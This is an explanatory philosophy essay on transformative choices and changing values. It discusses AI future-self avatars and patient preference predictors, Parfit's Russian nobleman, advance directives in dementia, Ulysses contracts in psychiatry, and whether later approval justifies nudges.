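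Participants answered questions about their goals and supplied a photo and a voice recording. Software aged the face by 30 years and copied the voice, and a language model wrote memories for an older self who had chosen a particular option. Participants then talked to one or more of these avatars for about seven to ten minutes. One group also met an avatar who had chosen option C, a third option that the system had invented from their answers. For example, someone torn between medicine and engineering might meet a professor of bioengineering. A control group of 37 thought about their decision in their usual way.

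| Avatars | People | Outcome measured | Rate | Control group | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 38 | Switched to A | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| B only | 39 | Switched to B | 15.4% | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| A and B | 38 | Switched to either | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| A, B and C | 40 | Chose the new option | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.019 |

Here *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the avatars had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant only if *p* is below 0.05. The abstract describes the effects of single avatars as significant, but neither effect meets that threshold. The control figure for B is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives it as 2.7 per cent.

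The result for option C is striking, but it rests on eight people out of 40, compared with one out of 37. The control group received no suggestion of a third option, so we can't tell from the trial whether the avatar mattered or a written suggestion would have worked as well. In Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, the decision scientist Simon van Baal says that people may be drawn to an option because it is new. He would have preferred a control group who talked to another person.

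More importantly, the trial measured what people said they would choose, not whether they fared better, and switching from medicine to bioengineering might be an improvement or a mistake. The avatars described only good outcomes, and nobody tested their simulated memories against real lives. The avatars also did not reduce people's inner conflict about the decision significantly more than thinking alone did. The trial is therefore evidence that a simulated future self can influence a choice, but not that it can predict what the person will value.

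Following the participants for 30 years would show whether they stuck with their choices and how satisfied they were. But by then the bioengineer would be judging the choice by values which that career had helped to form, much as the fiddler in Sweden would approve of having moved there.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

Philosophers debating whether machines could predict a changed self's values often draw on a proposal from medicine. When a patient is unable to decide, relatives may have to work out which treatment the patient would have chosen, and they often get it wrong. To help, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use a patient's demographic details and a large survey of people's treatment preferences in various situations to estimate what that patient would want.

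Critics replied that this would treat the patient as a typical member of a group and ignore their own reasons. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a personalised version in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, which would train a language model further on information about the individual patient. They haven't finished building it, but other researchers have tested a similar prototype using different methods. Its accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, at least as high as typical estimates for human surrogates.

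Such predictions are hard to check on the patients who need them. A patient who dies can't confirm the prediction, and one who recovers may have changed because of the illness. Researchers can instead ask people who can still make their own decisions what they would want in an imagined situation, and compare their answers with the predictions. This tests whether a system can predict people's present preferences about a possible future, but not whether those preferences would stay the same once they were in that situation.

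Another difference is that the predictor estimates what a patient would choose with the preferences they held when last able to decide, while someone deciding whether to become a parent wants to know which preferences would replace their current ones.

### Would a personal simulation know better?

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that personal data alone can't show what a changed self will value. For example, a predictor might know that you watch many baby videos, have photographed your friends' children and have written warmly about family life. It still couldn't infer how much you would value being a parent without a general rule connecting such behavior to how much people value parenthood.

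That rule could come from other people. Perhaps those who watched baby videos before having children tended to value parenthood more afterwards. The rule could also come from your own life. Perhaps you have usually enjoyed the options that you wrote about most warmly, though none of them was parenthood. Villiger thinks that the rule can't be based on how you yourself value being a parent, since you have never been one, and asks which prediction you should trust if the two rules give conflicting ones.

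Villiger also points out that a system can't use other people's utilities without a common scale. Words such as "liked" are easier to use, but people may understand them differently. A system could avoid numbers by inferring preferences from behaviour, as Netflix does with films, but this won't work if people don't know which option is better for them. A recommender can improve its predictions by changing its user, since someone who keeps watching what it recommends may come to like it.

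The dilemma correctly describes what such a prediction would rest on, but doesn't show that it would be unreliable. A doctor who predicts how you will react to a new drug also combines other people's reactions to that drug with facts about you. If two methods disagree, we can test which has better predicted the later values of people who made the same choice. Such a prediction could give you good evidence of what you will value, though not the first-hand knowledge of parenthood that L. A. Paul thinks an authentic choice needs.

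Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices*. They describe a hypothetical system that combines an AI simulation of a person's beliefs, values and personality with a model of the person's circumstances and of how people and institutions tend to behave. The system runs the two together many times, so that simulated events change the simulated person, whose actions then affect later events. Someone considering parenthood might receive a few typical life paths, each with a rough probability and a description written as if by the self who had lived it.

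Proponents argue that simulating a person's future self could in principle help them choose more rationally and authentically than statistics, testimony or imagination alone. A national average might hide that people with your temperament and finances usually find parenthood harder, and your own imagination might depend too much on your mood that day. An accurate simulation could correct both errors.

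Some of the evidence for feasibility is impressive, but it doesn't test whether a system can predict people's values after a transformative choice. Register and colleagues cite a study in which language models used recorded interviews to reproduce people's survey answers with 85 per cent accuracy, which is comparable to people's own consistency when they answer the same questions two weeks later. A system can predict answers over two weeks by assuming that people will stay much the same, but that assumption fails in a transformative choice. A better test would use data from before people had children to predict their values several years afterwards. The system would have to be more accurate than both a forecast that nobody's values change and a forecast that everyone's change by the average amount.

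Register and colleagues accept that some changes may be impossible to foresee, such as those that follow a profound spiritual experience. People may also conform to a prediction or rebel against it. Register and colleagues think the method would suit changes of career better than choices of partner, which also depend on another person's values and decisions.

Even a perfect forecast might not justify a choice. Suppose you know that joining a cult would make you an enthusiastic member. On one view, you should ask whether your present self can see the predicted values as a legitimate development of who you are, and a vivid account from your future self could help you answer. But such an account may also persuade you. If a few minutes with an avatar of their future self can change someone's choice of career, a long talk with a contented simulated cultist might make the cult's values seem like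 a legitimate development, so your approval would be partly a product of the simulation.

Villiger doubts that talking to a simulation would bring you closer to your future self than talking to a real parent who used to be like you. That seems right for now, since the parent has at least been through the change.

### What better prediction would settle

With accurate forecasts, people would no longer assume that their present tastes will last, expect a setback to hurt for longer than it will, or rely on an average that doesn't fit them. Some choices would then become easy, because one option would be better however they weighted their present and future selves.

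But correcting a mistaken prediction can also make a choice harder. If you now prefer to be childless and wrongly assume that you always will, childlessness seems better however you weigh your present self against your future self. Once you learn from an accurate forecast that you would come to love being a parent, the answer may depend on how much weight your present self gets. Villiger argues that AI can't tell you which weight is right, because that question is about what you ought to do rather than what will happen.

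## May an earlier self bind a later one?

Someone who expects their values to change may try to stop their later self from acting on the new ones. Parfit imagines a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will automatically give the land away, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

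In middle age, he does lose them. He asks his wife to revoke the document and tells her he releases her from her promise.

### What the wife owes, and to whom

Normally, a person who has received a promise can release the person who made it. If the husband is the same person she made the promise to and is thinking clearly, his request releases her, and she is free to revoke the document. Parfit notes that most of us believe a promise can be released in this way whatever it was about, so it makes no difference that she promised to ignore this request.

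The case would be different if the husband's judgement were impaired. Suppose you ask a friend never to give you cigarettes, even if you beg. The friend can refuse you later without thinking that you have become someone else, because addiction impairs judgement. If the wife thought her husband could no longer make considered judgements, she would owe it to him to go on refusing. But Parfit asks us to suppose that she doesn't think this.

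She might instead feel that the young man she married no longer exists, and that the cynical man asking her is only his later self. She then seems to have obligations to two different people. Her present husband can't release her from a promise she made to the young man, just as nobody can release you from a promise you made to a friend, now dead, to help his children.

| How she sees her husband | Whom she promised | May she revoke the document? |
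|---|---|---|
| The same man, thinking clearly | Him | Yes, once he releases her |
| The same man, with clouded judgement | Him | Not while his judgement is clouded |
| A later self | The young man | No, because nobody can release her |

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that talk of later selves undermines the whole arrangement. Parfit accepts that people can bind only their present selves by a promise. If the older man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away land that the older man would inherit. The wife has probably changed over twenty years too, so her younger self's promise and marriage vows may no longer bind her. If one replies that such changes are a matter of degree, then the husband, who has kept many of his memories and character traits, should also keep some of his right to release her.

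Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, also treats a person whose core principles have changed as a different self, but thinks that the later self may abandon the earlier one's plans, and that it would be inauthentic to carry them out. On this view, the older Russian may keep his estates. Viganò adds that the earlier self should leave the later one able to change course. A young athlete may train for a professional career, for example, but should also get an education.

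Describing the husband as two selves therefore doesn't settle which self has authority. It seems better to say that he is one man who has changed his mind. We may sympathise with the wife's refusal partly because the peasants need the land. If a young aristocrat had instead made his wife promise never to let him give his land away, and had later become a socialist, few people would think she had to hold him to it.

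### Advance directives in dementia

The Russian can still explain why he no longer agrees with his younger self. People with severe dementia often can't, and some of them have left an advance directive, an instruction about their future care given while they could still decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the usual legal view is that doctors should follow such a directive. This works well for patients who are permanently unconscious, because they have no new wishes. But a patient with dementia may come to enjoy a life that she once thought degrading.

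In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) defends following an advance directive by asking why we let people make choices that are bad for them. If the reason were that people usually know their own interests best, a directive would carry little weight, because people are poor judges of conditions they have never been in. But we let people smoke even when they think they shouldn't. Dworkin concludes that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values. Someone who cares about the character of their whole life will also care how it ends, so a decision they made while competent still stands after they lose competence. Dworkin calls this "precedent autonomy".

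Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one. Suppose an accident leaves him needing one to survive and, while competent, he finds that he wants to live. Dworkin thinks we should give it to him, even if we are sure that he will be appalled tomorrow. Now suppose he asks for blood only because the accident has temporarily deranged him. Dworkin thinks that giving it would violate his autonomy. The cases differ because he is able to change his mind only in the first. Regret can't explain the difference, since he would regret the transfusion in both.

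Dworkin accepts that this has "austere consequences". If a patient with severe dementia pleads for treatment that she refused in advance, respect for her autonomy requires doctors to withhold it. They may have other good reasons to treat her, such as humanity, but they would be acting against her autonomy. The argument applies only if she made such a decision. Her family can't invoke it by pointing out that she was always active and would have hated to live like this.

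In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin adds an argument about welfare that distinguishes experiential interests from critical ones. People have experiential interests in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. They have critical interests in having the things they value become a reality, such as a parent's interest in a child's success. An experiential interest lapses when the taste for the experience does, so there is no point in giving a woman the dolls she enjoyed as a girl. But Dworkin thinks a critical interest can last after the person stops caring about what they valued. If a sailor cared about preserving his beautiful wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies.

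### Should Margo have antibiotics?

Dworkin's main example is Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met while he was a medical student. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in what seemed a random order, yet Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo had earlier signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

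Dworkin would withhold them, because the directive was an exercise of her autonomy and her critical interest in avoiding such an ending outweighs her interest in more pleasant days.

Rebecca Dresser concludes in *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser 1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard advance directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. She argues that a decision made now can affect only the patient's present and future, so it can't make up for past interests that went unfulfilled. People may also be too pessimistic about living with dementia when they write a directive.

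Agnieszka Jaworska's answer depends on whether Margo still values anything. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's approach but argues that some patients with dementia can still form critical interests. Dworkin thinks this takes a sense of one's life as a whole, but Jaworska thinks it is enough to hold something to be good, to be able to say why, and to recognise that one could be wrong. A patient with a failing memory may still value her family or helping others but be too confused to act on those values, and the person making decisions for her can help her do so. If Margo has such values and they give her reason to live, she should have the antibiotics. If she merely enjoys her days, her earlier values still take priority on Jaworska's 1999 view.

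Jaworska's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry goes further, arguing that a patient's interest in surviving can outweigh her earlier interest in how her life story ends, even if she is no longer a person in the philosophical sense. A period of dementia at the end can do only so much damage to an otherwise successful life.

Siding with Margo's present self is easy because it keeps her alive. In Jaworska's example of Mr O'Connor, siding with the earlier self would keep him alive. He was deeply religious and thought it unacceptable to withhold life-saving treatment for any reason. As his Alzheimer's disease progressed, most of his religious beliefs faded, and now, grieving for his wife, he says he is ready to die. Anyone who would follow Margo's present wishes but not his may be relying on the value of life rather than on a view about which self has authority.

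Franklin-Hall (2024) argues in *Remaining True to Ourselves* that we needn't choose between a dementia patient's past and present outlooks as a whole. A person who drops a value normally replaces it with a considered judgement, or could at least explain why they no longer hold it. Don, who once wanted to stay single all his life but is now happily married, has changed his mind in this way, and can still see what appealed to him about being a bachelor. Someone whose dementia prevents her from understanding her old value has not changed her mind. Franklin-Hall quotes Dennis McKerlie's remark that "the disease changed her mind". Her old value therefore still counts, alongside whatever she cares about now. To weigh them, we can imagine showing her present life to her as she was just before the illness, and ask what she would want if she were about to live it.

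This is a good test of whether someone has changed their mind, but it is less clear that a value Margo can't understand still affects how well her life goes. Under the concurrence requirement, she gains nothing from getting what she no longer wants, so the case for following her directive has to rest on autonomy. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* rejects that argument too, arguing that respecting someone's autonomy means honouring only the desires we can still attribute to them.

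Much also depends on why Margo refused treatment. If she refused because she expected to be miserable, she was wrong, and her directive loses most of its force. But she may have thought life without her intellect would be degrading however pleasant it was. Her happiness doesn't show she was wrong about that, and in that case her doctors have to choose between respecting her earlier decision and doing what is good for her now.

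### Ulysses directives in psychiatry

Some people lose the capacity to make decisions during episodes of mental illness and regain it afterwards. Someone with bipolar disorder may know from experience that in a severe episode they will refuse treatment and may seriously harm themselves. In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, they consent in advance to the treatment they expect to refuse. The name comes from Homer's Ulysses, who told his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and to ignore him if he begged them to release him.

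In the Netherlands, these directives have had a specific legal basis since 2008. The procedure has four main steps:

1. A person aged 16 or over writes the directive with a mental health professional, and an independent physician confirms that the person has the capacity to do so.
2. The directive specifies when treatment should begin, what it should consist of and how long it may last.
3. When those circumstances arise, a second, independent psychiatrist reviews the case and a judge decides whether to authorise treatment.
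4. To change or revoke the directive, the person must meet the same conditions as for making it.

*Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* explains that a Dutch judge can normally authorise compulsory care only after finding that a mental disorder creates a risk of harm and that there is no voluntary alternative. According to Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, people who show only early warning signs don't usually meet such criteria, so a self-binding directive can allow doctors to act sooner. But authorisation can take more than four weeks, by which time much of the harm may have happened.

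Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025) compare Dutch law with German and Swiss law in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*. The table also includes England and Wales, which Scholten and colleagues cover.

| Country | What a psychiatric patient can arrange in advance |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | Involuntary treatment on terms the patient sets, if a judge authorises it |
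| Germany | Binding refusals of treatment, but not involuntary treatment on the patient's own terms |
| Switzerland | Preferences that doctors must consider but may override during involuntary commitment |
| England and Wales | A request for assessment and admission, which clinicians can take into account |

A German patient can therefore stop doctors from treating them later, but can't bind themselves to accept treatment. In England and Wales, a new Mental Health Act received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025 (Royal College of Psychiatrists, *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent*, 2026). Its section on *Help and information for patients* requires the NHS in England to arrange information about "advance choice documents" and help for some people to write them. This should make the documents more common, but doesn't by itself make them binding.

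Many patients support the idea. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey of 932 people with the condition, reached through the charity Bipolar UK. The survey asked whether it was a good idea for people to have their care plan respected even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of the respondents, 719 (77 per cent) thought it was, 90 (10 per cent) thought it wasn't, and nearly all the others were neutral.

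The researchers also analysed the reasons 565 of these people gave. Of the 463 supporters in this group, 411 (89 per cent) said their thinking was distorted when they were unwell. But 26 of the 65 opponents (40 per cent) said their thinking in those periods was still valid. One of them enjoyed being manic and said it helped them move their life on in ways they couldn't in hospital.

These figures may overstate support. Only about 5.6 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed the questionnaire, and the question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Most respondents were presumably well when they answered, so the survey mainly records the views of the self who would do the binding. But 36 per cent of the supporters who gave reasons had been detained under mental health law, compared with 25 per cent of the opponents, so support doesn't seem to come mainly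 from people who don't know what compulsory treatment is like.

In the studies that Scholten and colleagues compare, patients and professionals rarely worried that a patient's past and present selves might be different people. They worried more about practical problems, such as plans going out of date or being hard to find in a crisis. They also found it difficult to tell when someone had lost capacity. This matters because a directive is most useful early in an episode, when the person may still be able to decide. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that these contracts are usually meant to apply when the patient is most likely still legally competent. If so, enforcing one would probably override a competent person's change of mind, as in the Russian's case, rather than restrain someone who has lost capacity, as in Ulysses's.

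### When does an earlier wish have authority?

Four differences between these cases help explain why the earlier wish seems binding in some and not in others.

| Case | Why the wish changed | Will the change last? | What can't be undone? | Did they foresee it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Russian | He changed his mind | Probably | Losing the land | Yes |
| Margo | She lost capacity | Yes | Death, if doctors withhold treatment | The illness, but perhaps not her happiness |
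| Deranged Jehovah's Witness | He lost capacity | No | Death, or the transfusion | He foresaw asking, but perhaps not the derangement |
| Severe bipolar episode | Usually lost capacity | No | Suicide or other serious harm, if untreated | Yes, from earlier episodes |

The cause of the change in values seems to matter most. A competent person can consider their earlier wish and reject it, so enforcing it anyway overrules them. The wish may still bind someone who has lost that ability, because they can't withdraw it. But the ability is partly a matter of degree, and a strange new opinion doesn't prove that someone has lost it.

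If the loss of competence is temporary, the person will recover and have to live with the result. A doctor who follows a bipolar patient's directive can therefore both respect the patient's earlier decision and protect their future welfare. Margo won't recover, so her doctors can't appeal to what she will want later. But a brief change isn't enough to justify overruling a competent person, as Dworkin holds in the case of the Jehovah's Witness.

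Higher stakes call for better evidence that the earlier wish applies. A suicidal patient who is treated can usually reconsider later, but Margo can't if her antibiotics are withheld. This is a reason, though not a decisive one, to treat when in doubt. The Jehovah's Witness thinks a transfusion would be worse for him than death, so neither choice is safe by his own standards.

An earlier wish also has more authority if the person knew what they were deciding about. Someone who has had several manic episodes is in a better position to plan for the next one than Margo was to judge a life with dementia. But foresight isn't enough by itself, since the Russian predicted exactly how he would change and can still release his wife from her promise.

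### A promise to refuse fast food

Suppose Leila wants to eat better and asks Joe, who orders food for their flat, to refuse all her later requests for fast food. At eleven one night, tired and hungry, she asks him for a burger. Joe should refuse, because she predicted such requests, her craving will probably be gone by morning, and she loses little if he says no.

Joe is only declining to order the burger, and Leila can still go out and buy one. His refusal therefore doesn't have to conflict with Dworkin's view that people who give in to temptation are still exercising their autonomy. He would need a much better justification for locking the door to keep her in.

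Three months later, Leila tells Joe over breakfast that she has thought about it and would rather enjoy her food than worry about her diet. She has changed her mind, so she can release him, even though she originally asked him to refuse "all" requests. Joe may tell her he thinks she is making a mistake, but her old request no longer gives him a reason to refuse.

It may be hard for Joe to tell a change of mind from a craving, since Leila could say at eleven at night that she has reconsidered in either case. The Dutch rule on revoking a directive suggests a solution. Leila and Joe could agree that she can cancel the arrangement only in the state in which she made it, say after breakfast. A craving will probably have passed by morning, and if she really has changed her mind, she has to wait one night for her burger.

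Joe should also consider why Leila made her request. If they are stranded at a motorway service station where only the burger bar is open, she would hardly have wanted him to let her go hungry. She didn't think of this case when she asked, and refusing her a burger would do nothing for her health.

Now suppose that Leila is eighty, has severe dementia and loves burgers, and that Joe looks after her. She can't understand her old request, so she hasn't changed her mind about it. But if she made it to protect her health in later life, Joe now has little reason to enforce it. If she had instead avoided burgers because keeping kosher was part of belonging to her family and community, then on Franklin-Hall's view that value might still count, alongside the pleasure she now gets from eating them. Joe could respect both by giving her kosher burgers.

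## Is help successful if the person is glad of it afterwards?

Joe's refusal to order Leila a burger at eleven at night seems justified partly because she will probably be glad of it in the morning. Parents, doctors and friends often defend decisions they make for other people in the same way, by appealing to retrospective endorsement, a person's later approval of a choice or of someone's help. But if the help has changed what the person values, it is unclear how much their approval shows about whether the help succeeded.

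### Better off, as judged by themselves

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a standard for public policy in their 2008 book *Nudge*, where they hold that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that steers people towards one option without removing the others or making them much harder to choose. For example, a cafeteria might list salads before burgers, or an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out.

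In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) gives the example of Edna, a professor who wants to join her university's pension plan but keeps putting it off. When the university starts enrolling staff automatically, she is very glad. Sunstein compares nudges like this to a satnav, which picks the route to a destination the driver has chosen. This is "means paternalism", which helps people achieve ends they already have, whereas an ends paternalist would steer them towards ends the paternalist thinks are better.

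In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) writes that a government might defer to people's own judgement because, as John Stuart Mill argued, they usually know more than officials do about what is good for them. But they may also be misinformed, too optimistic or slow to act. Sunstein therefore would defer by default only to choices that are informed and largely free of such biases. Even then, he would let evidence about welfare override them.

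Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes the standard as a thought experiment in which we ask the person after the nudge whether they are glad of it, once they have all the relevant evidence, plenty of time and no flaws in their reasoning. We should ask whether they are glad that someone nudged them, not only whether they are glad of the choice, because some people would rather make their own mistakes. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, illustrates a similar difference with a parent who gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may welcome the money without thinking the parent was right to gamble.

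### When the help produces the approval

In a case that Pettigrew calls Happy Parent, he prefers to remain childless, but the government nudges him into adopting a child. He bonds with the child, as he expected to, and now strongly prefers being a parent. Afterwards he is glad of the nudge, so it meets Thaler and Sunstein's standard. But the government led him to do something he didn't want, knowing that he would come to want it. *Nudging for Changing Selves* (Cardiff University, 2021), a shorter essay by Pettigrew, adds that he might approve afterwards even if the government had used subliminal messages or emotional blackmail.

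Pettigrew takes this objection from an early draft by L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and Sunstein argue that the standard gives no unique answer about life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with their choice either way. They think assessing people's welfare directly might settle such cases, despite serious doubts about whether we can compare such different lives.

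The same thing can happen with much smaller choices. Sunstein's Mary has no settled view about health insurance, and she comes to prefer whichever plan is the default, whether it is a cheap one with limited cover or an expensive one with better cover. Sunstein replies that the standard still excludes any plan she would dislike, but accepts that we need some other assessment of her welfare to choose between these two.

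John Rawls gives a more extreme example, which Howard discusses. A psychiatrist considers giving a patient shock therapy that would replace one of her philosophical beliefs and leave her grateful for the treatment. Rawls thinks her gratitude would be irrelevant to whether the treatment was justified. The psychiatrist would be arguing in a circle if he appealed to her gratitude, because the treatment itself would produce it.

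Howard thinks Rawls rejects later approval too quickly. Piano lessons may cause the love of music for which a grown child thanks her parents, but she can still give good reasons for being grateful. Howard seems right, because if we ignored all approval that the help had caused, we would have to ignore much of what people say in favour of their education.

### Asking beforehand instead

Pettigrew would refuse the nudge if we asked him beforehand, but his earlier self isn't neutral, because he would be judging parenthood by the values it would replace. Those values have causes too, such as his upbringing and his friends, and coming first doesn't give them special authority. If only the earlier view counted, we would also have to rule out help that most people would welcome. For example, Sunstein's Jonathan likes talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off, and afterwards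 he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Small children often have no earlier view for their parents to consult.

Requiring approval both before and after would stop the government from nudging Pettigrew in Happy Parent. But it gives the wrong answer in a case he calls Unhappy Parent. In this case, he now values both lives highly and slightly prefers being a parent. If he remains childless, he will keep these values and feel slight regret. If he adopts, he will come to value being a parent very little, and being childless even less. So he would approve of a nudge towards adoption both before and after, although it would lead him into a life he valued very little when he could have had one he valued highly.

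A person might always prefer one of two lives but value the other more while living it, as with the village and the city in Bykvist's Case 4. When people say they are glad of a choice, we learn how they compare their life with the alternative, but not whether they think either is any good.

### Why "I'll be glad I did it" can mislead

People use the same reasoning about their own choices. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. Harman will be glad tomorrow to have worked on the paper, and so decides that working is the right choice. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby might also know that she would love the child and be glad she had it. But this seems a bad reason to have one now, since she would be much better prepared if she waited.

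To find the mistake, Harman sets aside cases in which the later gladness would be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence, such as when a drug makes people happy with terrible choices. The reasoning then seems to go as follows:

1. If I do this, I will later prefer to have done it, and that preference will be reasonable.
2. I will be at least as well informed then as I am now, and at least as good a judge.
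3. If I will reasonably prefer something later, and will be at least as well placed to judge it, I should prefer it now.
4. So I should prefer to do this now, and I should do it.

Harman rejects step 3. The step seems plausible because a similar principle may hold for beliefs. If you know that tomorrow, with better evidence, you will reasonably be confident that a bridge is unsafe, you should arguably be confident of it today. A belief is correct only if it is true, and whether the bridge is safe doesn't depend on when you consider it. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love, which can change over time.

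Once the girl has a child, her love for this particular child makes it reasonable for her to prefer that the child exists, even if she recognises that her life would have gone better had she waited. When she is deciding whether to conceive, there is no child for her to love, so she can't use that love as a reason. Her later gladness comes from her love for the child, so it doesn't show that having a baby at fourteen was the better choice.

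If she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too. Harman thinks she could still choose wrongly, because waiting would be so much better for her. Comparing how glad she would be in each case doesn't show which choice is better. Harman imagines a mother of four who can barely support her family and knows that a fifth child would leave them all considerably worse off. If the mother had the child, she would find the thought of life without it unbearable. If she didn't, she would be only mildly glad to have been sensible. She would be more glad if she had the child, but only because love is a stronger feeling than prudence.

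Harman also discusses parents who decide against a cochlear implant, a device that could help their deaf baby to hear. They may later be glad of this because they love the deaf adult he has become. Harman thinks their gladness is reasonable but that they should still have chosen the implant. This verdict assumes that it is worse to be deaf, which Howard says we don't have enough reason to believe. But the case of the fourteen-year-old casts doubt on step 3 whoever is right about deafness.

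The argument also applies to Happy Parent. Pettigrew's love for the child is a good reason for him to want to go on being a parent, but it doesn't show that adopting was the better choice or that the government was right to nudge him. It doesn't show that he is worse off, either.

Howard's solution is that help is justified if the person would reasonably be glad to have had it and would reasonably regret not having had it. This test doesn't settle the case of the deaf child, who would probably be glad of whichever choice his parents made, so they would have to decide on other grounds.

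Sometimes we also have a reason to distrust one of the two approvals. Howard retells the story of an old circus clown whose father broke his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically, and who blessed his father for it. If his father had spared him, he would probably have been glad of that too. But the injured son may be glad only because he is making the best of the few options left to him, and we wouldn't have this reason to doubt the uninjured son's gladness. The father should therefore not break his son's legs.

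Comparing both options this way is an improvement, but Howard's rule seems to fail in Unhappy Parent. Pettigrew would be glad to have adopted and would regret not adopting, so the rule supports the nudge, even though he would value his life far more if he had no child.

### Pettigrew's test for nudges

Pettigrew keeps the idea of consulting the person's view both before and after the nudge, but bases it on their aggregate utility, the weighted average he thinks people should use when they choose for themselves. The test has four steps:

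1. For each outcome, find out how each of the person's selves who exist in it would rate it.
2. Average those ratings, using the weights that the person gives their selves before the nudge.
3. Average them again, using the weights that the person would give afterwards.
4. Allow the nudge only if the outcome it leads to scores higher both times.

Pettigrew gives these ratings for the two adoption cases:

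| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before the choice or if he doesn't adopt | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before the choice or if he doesn't adopt | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Suppose that before the choice he gives his present self three-quarters of the weight and his future self one-quarter. In Happy Parent, parenthood then scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. Childlessness scores 12 whatever the weights, because he would rate it at 12 throughout a childless life. After adopting, his present self is the parent, so if he still gives his present self three-quarters of the weight, parenthood scores ¼ × 8 + ¾ × 128 = 98. Parenthood scores higher than childlessness both times, so the nudge passes.

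In Unhappy Parent, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 beforehand and childlessness scores 120, so the nudge fails, which is the right result.

The result for Happy Parent is more surprising, because the nudge that made Thaler and Sunstein's standard look wrong also passes this test. Pettigrew accepts this because, with these weights, the prospective parent should choose to adopt even though he now prefers to be childless, so the government is only helping him do what he should choose anyway.

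### What a helper would need to know

To apply the test, a helper has to know how the person would rate each life now and later, on a common scale, and how much weight the person gives each self. People rarely talk about these weights, but Pettigrew thinks we can infer them from what people say, what they have chosen before and how others like them choose. If someone says they don't recognise themselves in the parent they would become, they probably give that future self little weight.

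Many people have never set such weights. Suppose Pettigrew hasn't, but would set them in favour of staying childless if he thought about it. He thinks the government should not nudge him to adopt, because a government with this power could shape what its citizens want, much as it could by putting party propaganda in schools. He doesn't object simply to others shaping his values, since families and friends do that all the time. The danger is smaller if there is strong evidence that he would set his weights in favour of adopting, because the government could then lead people only towards ends they would have chosen.

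The helper and the person may also disagree about what is rational. Suppose an official wants to nudge you into raising your monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. You care so little about your retired self that you would rather keep the £60, and the official thinks this is irrational. Pettigrew argues that the official should nearly always go by your view of rationality, unless you hold it only because of misleading evidence. He concludes that governments may sometimes nudge people into choices that change their values, but that the knowledge governments need to do this is hard to get.

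A more serious objection is that even a helper who knew everything could still justify a change by making the person approve of it strongly enough, which was the original problem with Thaler and Sunstein's standard. In Happy Parent, adopting wins beforehand as long as the future self has more than a thirtieth of the weight. If Pettigrew gives that self only a hundredth, the nudge fails, but the government could make it pass by adding a treatment that made him love being a parent even more. If he would then rate parenthood at 410, it scores 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 410 = 12.02, just above the 12 for childlessness.

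Pettigrew could reply that he may give this self even less weight as its values diverge from his own. If the weight fell fast enough, this would rule out the treatment. But he also thinks people must normally give every self some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent, and loving one's child is not. The test also doesn't directly consider the method of persuasion. A person who hates manipulation might rate an outcome lower because it involved subliminal messages, but the messages could also stop the person from objecting to manipulation. A helper therefore also seems to need a separate test of how the person's values change, such as whether the person can direct or stop the process.

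### What later approval can show

Later approval doesn't make a choice right, but it is usually a sign that the choice was right. Harman, for example, will be glad to have worked on the paper because working on it is the better option, which is also why it is the right choice.

Approval is most reliable when the help has not changed the person's values. Edna wanted a pension before the university enrolled her in one and is glad to have it now, so we can be fairly confident that the university understood what she wanted.

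A person whose values have changed still knows better than the helper what their new life is like. But the helper will learn more by asking how the person's life is going than by asking whether they are glad of the help. In Unhappy Parent, Pettigrew would say that he is glad he adopted but that his life is going badly.

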